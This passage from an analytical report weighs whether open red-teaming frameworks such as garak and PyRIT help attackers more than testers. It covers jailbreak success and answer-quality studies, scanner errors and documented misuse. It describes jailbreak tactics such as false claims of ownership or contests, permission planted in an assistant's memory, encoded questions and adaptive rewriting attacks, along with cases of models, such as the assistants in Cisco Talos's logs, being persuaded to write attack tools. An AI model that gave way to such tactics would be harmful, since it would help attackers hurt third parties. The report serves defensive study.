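Attackers use 32% of the flaws with public code and 7% of the flaws without it, so the code seems to make an attack more than four times as likely, even though it has no effect. Comparing flaws that are equally easy to exploit would reveal the mistake, but that requires a good measure of how easy each flaw is to exploit. The standard severity score is not enough. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) concludes that the score does not capture all the factors that drive exploitation.

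A second problem is that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its disclosure, which makes it a zero-day. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites Charrier and Weiner, who tracked 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and found that attackers had exploited 97 of them (70%) before disclosure. Exploit code that appears after the first attack can't have caused it, and the attack may have prompted someone to write the code.

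Later publication can still make an existing attack much more common. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also describes an older study by Bilge and Dumitras, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once these flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose, in some cases 100,000-fold. Disclosure usually brings patches, news coverage and exploit code, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the code alone. But it suggests that attacks can spread from a few skilled groups to far more people after publication.

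Prices in criminal markets also suggest that access matters. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined an underground market where exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. Exploits that members discussed more were more likely to be used in real attacks, while expensive ones were less likely to be used on a large scale. If a high price discourages attackers, a free working version should encourage some of them. This too is a correlation, and it may arise because sellers can charge more for an exploit that suits a few selective buyers. Still, buyers probably wouldn't pay thousands of dollars for exploit code if having it made no difference.

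### What defenders do with exploit code

Defenders can use the same code to recognise an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents Encore, a program that turns Python exploit code into rules for finding traces of the attack in a company's logs. The study checked 1,186 flaws disclosed since 2019 that are on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. For 651 of them, Encore could interpret every action in the Python code that would leave a trace in the logs.

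The study also measured how long defenders currently wait for such rules. Of the 45 flaws it evaluated, 37 had a published detection rule. For 33 of these 37, Python exploit code was public a median of 22 days before the first rule. During that time, attackers could run the code, but companies that relied on published rules had none to detect it with. A company with a program like Encore, or with someone able to write the rule by hand, could have used the same code to create a rule the day the code came out.

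The benefit of publishing exploit code depends on whether defenders use it. A large company with a security team may turn it into a test or a rule within hours, but a small one usually waits for a supplier to do so, while attackers can use the code immediately. This supports garak's aim of making tests easy enough for small organisations to run, because published attacks do little for an organisation that can't use them. The number of published modules is therefore a poor measure of defensive value.

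### Which open tools attackers adopted

Garak and PyRIT are complete tools, so evidence on how such tools are used is more relevant than evidence on single exploits. In October 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, presented a map of which attacker groups used which open offensive tools. He searched malware samples and published attack reports for 129 tools and found that attackers of all kinds used them, from minor criminals to groups working for governments.

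Attackers often adopted tools for controlling infected computers remotely and libraries that hide code in another program's memory. They seldom adopted tools that took a lot of understanding to operate, even powerful ones. Litvak therefore suggested that developers who publish such tools could make them more complex to use, or leave unusual values in them to help defenders recognise the output.

His map establishes that attackers use open tools, but it is weaker evidence of marginal uplift. A government's hacking group can write its own software and may borrow a public tool to save time or to make its attacks harder to tell from other people's. The search could find only tools that leave recognisable code behind or have been written about. A list of groups also doesn't show how many attacks each one carried out, or how many would have failed without the tool.

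The finding about difficulty is the most useful one for maintainers. If attackers avoid powerful tools because they are awkward to use, then easier installation, better documentation and simpler commands can increase misuse without adding any attack. PyRIT's scanner is an example of this kind of usability work. The same difficulties also put off the small firms that stand to gain most from a red-teaming framework, so Litvak's first suggestion would hinder defenders too, though his second would hinder them very little.

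### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike shows the limits of the obvious alternative to publishing a tool, which is to keep its code closed and choose its customers. It is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. Its owner, now called Fortra, vets customers before selling them a licence. Criminals, including ransomware gangs, still obtained copies, removed the licence checks and shared the altered copies for years.

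In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group for sharing security information among health organisations, announced a US court order that let them disrupt servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's tool for simulating attacks. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international police operation against such copies. Europol reported that police had given internet companies 690 addresses linked to criminal use, and that 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said it was observing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier.

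Fortra has an interest in that figure, and it can count only the copies it finds. Some attackers may have hidden their servers better or switched to another program. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that criminal and state-backed groups were adopting Sliver, a free and open-source tool with a similar purpose. A drop in pirated copies of Cobalt Strike therefore does not necessarily mean a drop in attacks. Even so, an 80% fall suggests that something can still be done after a tool has leaked.

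Vetting failed to keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, but the licence helped Fortra go to court afterwards, because the pirated copies infringed its rights. NVIDIA and Microsoft couldn't do the same for garak and PyRIT, whose licences allow anyone to copy and change them. An attacker using Cobalt Strike also needs a server that stays in contact with the infected computers, and investigators can search the internet for such servers. A red-teaming framework runs on the user's own machine and sends text to a model, often through an ordinary account, so police may have nothing to find and shut down. The company that hosts the model is better placed to notice the misuse.

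### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The finding most favorable to open tools in this record is that publication seems to make defenders act sooner and attacks end sooner. In conventional software, this happens because a patch closes one particular flaw. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* describes this process for the Apache web server. Users report a possible flaw, a team of experts checks the report, and developers write a fix. The public learns about the flaw when the fix comes out.

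Jailbreaks often have no such fix. Derczynski and colleagues describe the weaknesses of language models as "an open class", meaning nobody can list them all, even for a single model. If blocking one wording leaves others open, attackers still get the head start that Mitra and Ransbotham measured, but the attacks may not end early. The record from conventional security would then make publication look better than it is for jailbreaks.

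Exploit code usually works against one flaw in one product, often only in certain versions. But Derczynski and colleagues note that some automatically generated jailbreaks are highly transferable, so text made for one model may also work on others. A single published module can therefore affect several companies at once, and a fix by one company doesn't protect the rest.

The way fixes reach users supports the opposite conclusion, at least for hosted models. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo found that organisations were slow to update their web servers, and that news that an update repaired a severe flaw did not make them install it any sooner. Organisations that hosted their websites on cloud platforms tended to update faster. A fix to a hosted model avoids this delay because customers don't have to install it.

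Applications built on downloaded models are closer to those neglected web servers, and are probably harder to fix. An organisation running an old web server can install a finished patch, but one running an old open-weight model may have to replace the model, retest the whole application and accept that its answers will change. If firms ignore a free update for a severe flaw in a web server, a published jailbreak or prompt-injection module is unlikely to make them do this extra work.

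Exploit code matters partly because few people can write it, but Derczynski and colleagues say that anyone with internet access and a decent command of natural language is a potential adversary of a language model. The comparison with exploit code therefore fits adaptive modules better than static ones, because such a person can do without a static module by copying a paragraph into a chatbot.

Researchers who study attacks on language technology also publish working code less consistently than those in conventional security. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on such attacks were "functionally closed-source". In conventional security, a full disclosure normally includes the code that other researchers and defenders need. Without it, according to the study, defenders must rebuild the attack from the paper, and a malicious reader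 may benefit from the delay. A framework that adds these attacks as modules therefore matters most, to both testers and attackers, when the original researchers released no working code.

Conventional security has records that AI security lacks. Each publicly known software flaw gets a standard identifier, so researchers can match its disclosure date with the date of a patch and with alerts from hundreds of firms. A jailbreak has no fixed boundary, because someone can reword it in thousands of ways, and the logs that would show its use belong to the companies that host the models. Until those companies share the logs, researchers can't repeat Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison for jailbreaks. They can, however, run experiments that control who gets a tool and what it is used against, which researchers studying software flaws mostly could not do.

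## Experiments on how much the tools help attackers and testers

The most direct way to measure marginal uplift would be to give a red-teaming framework to a random half of a group of people and compare their results with the other half's. None of the published experiments closest to this question did this. Researchers have instead measured parts of the problem, such as how often automated attacks succeed, how good a jailbroken model's answers are, and how reliably the tools recognise a successful attack.

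### Automated and manual attempts on Crucible

Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming software, also runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI models. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a string of characters that the model has been told to keep secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. It counted each user's work on one challenge as a single case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they automated at least some of the work, and in 47.6% of cases where they worked entirely by hand.

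The measure of success is unusually reliable because the site can check the secret directly, without a detector to interpret the reply. Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap doesn't come from their picking easier ones. But only 347 cases, about 5% of the total, involved any automation, and on some challenges only one or two automated users succeeded.

A bigger problem is that users chose their own method. Someone who can write an attack script probably knows more about security than someone who can't, and might have done better by hand too. Someone who gives up after three prompts also counts as a manual failure. But people who solve a challenge by hand in a minute have no reason to write a script, so the automated cases probably include many users who had already struggled, which would bias the comparison against automation. That may be why users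 who mixed manual and automated work succeeded less often (63.1%) than those who only automated (76.9%).

Users did not report how they worked, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs. They first classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious sessions. The "automated" label therefore partly reflects the number of attempts, and people who make many attempts tend to succeed more often whatever software they use.

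The number of attempts probably explains much of automation's advantage. Fewer than 2% of attempts on Crucible succeeded, but automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, eight attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 100 attempts would do so 87% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that has failed often fails again after small changes. Still, using a script can greatly improve a person's results even if none of its prompts is especially good.

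Successful users took a median of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand. The paper reports that manual work was 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight.

An advantage that depends on volume may help testers more than attackers. A company that hosts a model can notice hundreds of similar requests from one account and slow them down or close the account, whereas a tester with the owner's permission can send as many as the budget allows. Crucible welcomes automated traffic and supplies sample code for it, so its figures probably overstate what an attacker would gain against a commercial service that watches for such patterns. The figures also don't measure how much of the gain depends on a framework, because the logs don't record who used garak or PyRIT. A short script that repeats variations of a prompt may provide much of the same benefit.

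### An agent that chooses and runs the attacks

Dreadnode's newer tool can be used without writing even a short script. In the case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, the operator described what to test in plain language, and an AI agent chose the attacks, ran them against Meta's open-weight model Llama Scout, and scored the replies. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, for 68 goals. The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%.

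The 85% figure seems to count some refusals as successes. It matches the 573 "findings" that the agent recorded from its 674 attacks. But the same results show only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 cases of partial compliance, and the other 253 attacks ended in refusals. So at least 152 of the 573 findings must be refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks gives a success rate of 59.5%, and adding partial compliance raises it to 62.5%.

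Even the lower figure depends on an automated judge. Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model, both wrote the attacks and scored the replies. The paper warns that such judges can misclassify replies or overstate their severity. The software lets a person correct the scores, but the results include no separate rate after human review. The goals of the attacks also varied widely in seriousness. They included ransomware, but one of the highlighted successes was a job advertisement in gendered language.

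The case study gives no result for the same 68 requests sent plainly, so it lacks the baseline needed to judge marginal uplift. Some of the replies counted as successes may have been available to anyone who asked. The model also seems to have been easy to attack, since the agent still reported success 80% of the time when it used its attack methods without further disguising the request.

Dreadnode also had no control group for its claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. It didn't give the same task to expert operators using garak or PyRIT, and it says that a comprehensive assessment with the agent takes days. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper and helped create PyRIT, told Help Net Security in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still outperform the agent at long chains of reasoning and at finding new kinds of attack. The operators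 in the case study also worked for the company that built the agent. The study therefore shows that an expert can run hundreds of adaptive attacks in an afternoon without programming. Many beginners probably could too, but nobody tested that.

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing the paper, which reproduces harmful replies from the company's Llama Scout model. He said the work was mainly for awareness and research, and he had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks. Advance notice might have helped Meta improve later versions and helped companies that host the model add filters, though Meta couldn't have fixed copies that people had already downloaded.

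He also reported that the model directing the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because it takes the tester's goal to be harmful. Well-safeguarded models refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, so Dreadnode used a Kimi model. Attackers face the same refusals and can also switch models, but a tester may have less choice, for example if an employer allows only certain models. The models also refuse on the subjects where a developer most needs to know how its own model behaves, and Dreadnode had not finished its tests on some of those subjects at the time of the interview.

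### How good the jailbroken answers are

A high attack success rate doesn't mean that the attacker gets anything useful. One paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. GPT-4 stopped refusing, but its replies were mostly vague or incoherent and didn't give the requested information.

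They built a test, StrongREJECT, that scores usefulness as well as willingness. It contains 313 requests that the major developers prohibit. A judge model records whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with each rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

**Score = 0 if the model refuses; otherwise (specific + convincing) ÷ 2**

A reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. To check the judge, five people rated each of 1,361 replies, and its scores came close to theirs. A simple search for refusal phrases overestimated the usefulness of the replies by an average of 0.48 on the same scale. A framework that relies on such a search can therefore greatly overstate how much its attacks help a misuser.

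Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most did poorly. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5, and the best reached 0.74. But when they took the most successful method for each request, the average rose to 0.95 on GPT-4o and higher on the other two models.

So an attacker who runs a library of mostly weak jailbreaks and keeps the best reply can get nearly complete coverage. However, the researchers had a tested scoring system to pick the best reply. An attacker who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right, so a framework's scorer could matter as much to that attacker as its jailbreaks.

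StrongREJECT can't measure how much these answers help an attacker. The researchers chose requests that someone with internet access could find a good answer to within an hour, partly so that publishing the replies would do no harm. Even an answer with a perfect score therefore saves an attacker about an hour at most. The test doesn't cover dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

The ratings also measure whether an answer is convincing, which isn't the same as correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a safe way to measure correctness. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

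**Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ normal accuracy**

The calculation leaves out questions the model still refuses, so it measures the quality of the answers, not how often the attack works. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally answers 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. One attack imposed a tax of 91%, which cut accuracy to about 8.5%.

The tax varied widely across the eight attacks, and an attack's success rate did not predict it. Attacks that retrained the model or showed it many examples of the forbidden behaviour reduced its accuracy only slightly. The 91% loss came from PAIR, an adaptive attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. TAP, a related adaptive attack that PyRIT also offers, caused large losses too.

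PAIR had been one of the two most effective methods in StrongREJECT, so the two studies' results for it seem to conflict. The difference in tasks may explain this. A general request loses fairly little when reworded, and a fluent answer can earn a high rating even if some details are wrong. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a small change in wording or a distracting story can cause the model to miss it. If so, adaptive attacks may give an attacker good general text but unreliable technical instructions.

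### The loss is smaller on newer models

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that more capable models lose less capability when jailbroken. They compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the tax stayed high for most attacks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later got a different result on newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave the models five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and counted the best result, as a persistent attacker might.

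Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the test, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The stronger models could decode the question and still had the capacity to answer it.

So it is no longer safe to assume that jailbreaks make models much less capable, as they did in the 2024 and 2025 results. The 2026 result comes from a company testing its own models, but the company has little reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on it. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

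The results don't cover every kind of attack. Each of the 28 jailbreaks alters a question in a fixed way, without needing another model to rewrite it for each attempt. They did not include PAIR and TAP, which caused the worst losses in the earlier study. Nobody seems to have measured those losses on a model as strong as Opus 4.6. That missing evidence is particularly relevant to PyRIT, which relies on adaptive attacks.

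Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. Across all the models, the loss averaged 12.0% on the biology questions that mostly test recall and 21.8% on the set that needs the most reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost an average of 40%. That test used only some of the jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but it suggests that a jailbreak is less useful to someone who wants a model to complete a long technical job than to someone who wants a fact.

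The average also doesn't represent the best attack. An automated search produced the jailbreak that was most effective in the set at getting past Anthropic's filters, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it. Most of the others don't get past those filters at all, so the small accuracy losses they cause matter only on services with weaker protection.

These results affect the value of maintenance. A jailbreak module from 2024 may have produced mostly poor answers from the models of its time. If it still works on a stronger model, the same code will produce better answers. Maintainers who connect the framework to that model can therefore raise the harm per success in the earlier formula without adding an attack. However, developers train against old attacks, and many modules will fail on the new model.

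### When the attacker has an easier option

Someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to break a well-defended model if another one will answer. Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, tested how far this is true for cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company ran 1,849 human-written prompts on six models in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and used 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on.

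The leading open-weight model gave such replies to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

A jailbreak tool gives an attacker less uplift if an open-weight model would already answer some of the same requests. In an invented example, an attacker has 100 requests. A closed model answers none of them without the tool and 60 with it. An open-weight model answers 44 without the tool, including 40 of those 60. If the two models' answers are equally good, the tool adds only 20 answers.

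The 44% may underestimate what a determined attacker could get. The test used single prompts with no follow-up, and a person who downloads a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. But the prompts already contained persuasive tactics, so a beginner's plain requests might get fewer answers. The result also depends on how the judge model classified answers as specific enough to act on, and it covers only computer attacks.

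The more serious limit is that the answers may not be equally good. A weaker model's answer probably works well enough for a phishing email or a simple scanning program, but it may not for a long intrusion into a well-defended network. According to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that Oathout and colleagues cite, models could complete 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. A 2023 model would have been little use for most of these tasks, even if it was willing to help. When only the strongest closed models can do the job, the open-weight alternative is almost no help, and nearly all of the 60 answers in the example count as uplift.

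Jailbreak tools therefore probably add little for common, low-skill harms and could add much more for the few harms that need the most capable models. Those models also lost the least accuracy in Anthropic's tests, and some of them are the hardest to break. A tool that fails against them gives no uplift, and Scale's test doesn't measure what garak or PyRIT could get from them. The boundary between the two groups of harms also moves as open-weight models improve, so any assessment of a module by this method needs a date.

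This reasoning does not apply to prompt injection. An attacker who wants to steal messages from a particular firm's e-mail assistant has to attack the model that the firm uses and cannot substitute a more permissive one. Easy access to open-weight models therefore reduces the concern about many jailbreak modules but not about prompt-injection modules.

### How reliable the scanners are for testers

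Far fewer experiments measure how much the tools help testers. The most relevant is in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), in which Fujitsu researchers compared four open tools (garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard) by running them on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and Command R. They used about 5,000 attack prompts and labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand to check the tools' classifications.

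The table gives the range of attack success rates each tool reported across the four models, and the largest margin of error the researchers calculated for those rates. It leaves out one garak category that had only 41 prompts.

| Tool and type of test | Prompts | Reported success rate | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 17% |
| garak, prompts that invite biased or harmful continuations | 2,852 | 11–25% | 26% |
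| garak, harmful or insecure code | 252 | 46–82% | 18% |
| PyRIT, single-turn jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 16% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn attacks | 20 | 9–45% | 23% |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 13% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 16% |
| CyberSecEval, harmful or insecure code | 757 | 10–20% | 20% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 45–51% | 14% |

Some of the margins of error are larger than the success rates themselves. CyberSecEval's reported success rate for code attacks on Command R was 10%, with a margin of error of 19%. garak's worst result, on the same model, was a 23% success rate with a margin of 26%. Brokman and colleagues equate that margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. A tester comparing two models by such scores could easily choose the less safe one.

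Detectors that search for fixed words easily misclassified replies. One counted the word "unethical" as a refusal when the model was offering to write unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon. Judge models made subtler errors. One flagged harmful information in half of a reply but rated the whole reply safe because the other half was a refusal. PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on judge models, were the most reliable overall.

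Like outdated attacks, a detector that misses successful attacks can falsely reassure a tester. Testers rely on detectors because they have too many replies to read, while an attacker can usually see whether the model has answered. Better detectors are therefore one of the most useful things maintainers can add for testers. The StrongREJECT judge is evidence that detectors can do better than simple phrase matching.

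The choice of tool makes this harder for small organisations. Brokman and colleagues recommend garak to testers who want wide coverage from ready-made tests, and say that PyRIT requires significant work on prompts. Garak therefore best suits a firm without security staff, but it also had the largest detection error.

The comparison used versions from the second half of 2024, and both projects have changed a lot since then. garak has added confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty from testing a limited number of replies but don't correct a detector that misreads them. A later paper, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), compares its method for finding models' weaknesses with 11 of garak's 33 probe categories. It excludes jailbreaks and doesn't repeat the hand-labelled check. There seems to be no newer published error rate for either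 garak or PyRIT.

Brokman and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone became safer. They didn't compare the scanners with a person testing by hand, or check whether developers fixed what the scanners found. Evidence on fixes comes more from records of real use, such as Microsoft's work with PyRIT on its Phi-3 models, than from experiments.

### What a randomised trial would need

Someone could run the missing experiment with existing methods. A platform like Crucible could offer a ready-to-use copy of garak or PyRIT to randomly chosen users. Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't would prevent skilled users' tendency to choose automation from biasing the results.

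The trial could use the approach of Nikolić and colleagues to avoid producing dangerous material. Participants would be scored only on the correct answers they got from a model trained to refuse mathematics. Everyone would have access to the internet and to attacks already published on forums, so the result would measure what the tool added. A third group could receive a year-old version of the tool. The difference in results between the old and new versions would estimate the uplift from a year of maintenance, which no existing study addresses.

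If half of the people without the tool succeed, such a trial needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 70% takes only about 90 in each group. Crucible attracted 1,674 users in 400 days, so even the larger trial looks feasible, though many of those users made only a few attempts.

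The same design would work for testers. The researchers would give every participant the same application with the same planted weaknesses, and count how many each participant found and fixed. They would then have to attack the repaired application with prompts that no version of the tool contains, because a participant could otherwise do well just by blocking the tool's own prompts.

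## Reports of attackers using open tools

As of October 2026, web and news searches turn up no documented case of anyone using garak or PyRIT to do harm. An anonymous wiki entry titled *PyRIT* says that "attackers and defenders both use" Microsoft's toolkit, but it names no attacker and describes no incident. Misuse could still be fairly common, because a public report requires someone to notice the attack, identify the software used and publish the finding.

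### Why misuse could go unreported

A red-teaming framework sends text to a model, just as ordinary users do. Some people who misused garak would still reveal that they were using it. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the instructions for a service that runs garak, lists default settings that label requests with garak's name and web address. The default run also makes about 79,000 requests, which a model provider would almost certainly notice. But anyone can change the label, and an attacker who wants one forbidden answer can run a single probe.

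Jailbreak prompts are poor evidence of where they came from. According to garak's documentation, online communities wrote many of the jailbreaks in its "do anything now" family, so a provider that finds one in its logs can't tell whether the user ran garak or copied the text from a forum. PyRIT's adaptive attacks are hard to trace because they have no fixed wording to search for.

Model providers also rarely name the software that attackers used. Their threat reports mostly describe who the attackers were and what they wanted. Companies whose AI applications are attacked may publish nothing, and the newsletter *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* expresses doubt that most of them are looking for attacks.

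A hypothetical example shows how strong the lack of reports is as evidence. Suppose providers detect 10% of the people who misuse a tool, publish reports on 20% of those they detect, and name the tool in 10% of those reports. The chance that any one misuser's activity leads to a public report naming the tool is then 0.2%.

| People misusing the tool in a year | Chance that no report names it |
|---|---|
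| 20 | 96% |
| 300 | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% |

With these numbers, we would expect no reports if there were 20 misusers, and the absence of reports would be unsurprising if there were 300, the figure in the earlier worked example. It would be strong evidence against there being 3,000. If providers notice or publish less than assumed here, even thousands of misusers could go unreported.

### What people have used against AI models

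*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best record of early jailbreaking. It examines 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identifies 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, which suggests that most posters were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks in 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

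Shen and colleagues tested these amateurs' prompts on six models, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited, on subjects from malware to political lobbying. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. With one, the average rose to 68.5%, and the best prompt got answers 99.8% of the time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. In 2023, then, someone who wanted to get past ChatGPT's refusals could copy a prompt from a website, and a framework that replayed the same prompt would have helped them very little.

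That changed somewhat in November 2023, when OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT. About 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time against it. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A person can make such changes by hand, but garak's buffs make them automatically, and a framework can keep trying versions until one works. So a framework probably helps attackers more once developers start blocking known prompts.

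The public collection is incomplete. Some Discord users asked others to keep their prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported in May 2026 that some people still keep new jailbreaks to themselves. Many people posted jailbreaks for fun, so a post alone is not evidence that the person wanted to hurt anyone.

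In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that a handful of attackers had pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini, Google's AI model, and added a request for malicious code at the end. Gemini refused these requests. In November 2025, the researchers reported that an attacker with links to China had claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition with practice targets, and got help that Gemini had previously refused. Neither approach requires any software beyond a chat window.

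Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 involved more organised criminals. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused the group of collecting exposed customer credentials for AI services, including Microsoft's, and selling access to them. Buyers also got instructions for producing forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. Members of the group wrote their own software to get around the services' controls. Microsoft's public account of the case doesn't mention PyRIT, which Microsoft developed and is well placed to recognise.

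Criminals also sell products that depend on jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Critics of open frameworks worry most about sellers like this, because one skilled person's jailbreak can serve every customer. Such sellers also have a commercial reason to keep testing whether their jailbreaks still work, and frameworks are designed for that kind of testing.

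### Do attackers use research-grade methods?

Many researchers who attack machine-learning models use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the model's output. A program can use them to adjust an input step by step until it fools the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and five co-authors (2022) disputed the practical importance of this work, arguing that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given defences against sophisticated ones a low priority. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, for example by blurring or cropping a company's logo.

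According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), researchers studying older systems, such as filters for malicious web pages, were unable to identify an attacker who computed gradients. Like the lack of reports on garak, this doesn't establish that no such attacker exists. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about gradients for systems that detect network intrusions, reasoning that attackers can't see inside the model they want to fool and that simple blind changes to the input are easier to make.

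Access is less of an obstacle with language models. Anyone can use gradients from an open-weight model to generate jailbreaks and try them on a closed model, and some will transfer. Attackers may not even need to do the computing, because NVIDIA's default list of probes includes stored results from a gradient-based method and two other automated attacks. A beginner can replay these without understanding the research. If attackers still avoid such methods, it is probably because simple ones work.

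*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's threat research group Talos, supports that explanation with unusually direct evidence, the logs that AI coding assistants had left on attackers' machines. Attackers usually claimed to own the target, or described the work as a contest or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays people to report flaws. Some split a suspicious job into harmless-looking pieces. One wrote a claim of permission into the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

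Models sometimes refused. One began refusing requests from a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after the first one kept refusing, and the uncensored model did the work, as Scale AI's comparison of models would suggest.

Talos gives no count of attackers or success rate, and it saw only those careless enough to leave their logs where others could find them. Anyone skilled enough to run PyRIT against a commercial model may also know how to delete the evidence. The logs also come from people persuading an assistant to work for them, so they provide almost no evidence about prompt injection. Still, Apruzzese's argument has held up better than one might expect after four years of much stronger AI. The attackers in these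 logs could usually persuade the assistant with a sentence, so they had little reason to learn garak.

### HexStrike AI, Strix and similar tools

The closest documented misuse involves AI-driven penetration-testing tools. HexStrike AI is free software that lets an AI model operate more than 150 security programs, including nmap and Metasploit. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals had started discussing it on underground forums soon after its release. They wanted to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage network traffic, and some claimed to have succeeded. Forum posts are weak evidence, since people who sell access to hacked systems have a reason to exaggerate. In February 2026, however, Google reported that APT31, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government, had tried HexStrike AI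 while using Gemini to plan tests against American targets.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* gives more detail. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that imitate badly protected AI systems and record what visitors do. It reports that three operators tried to use these decoys as free computing power for AI agents between March and May 2026, though all the incidents it dates took place on 19 and 20 March.

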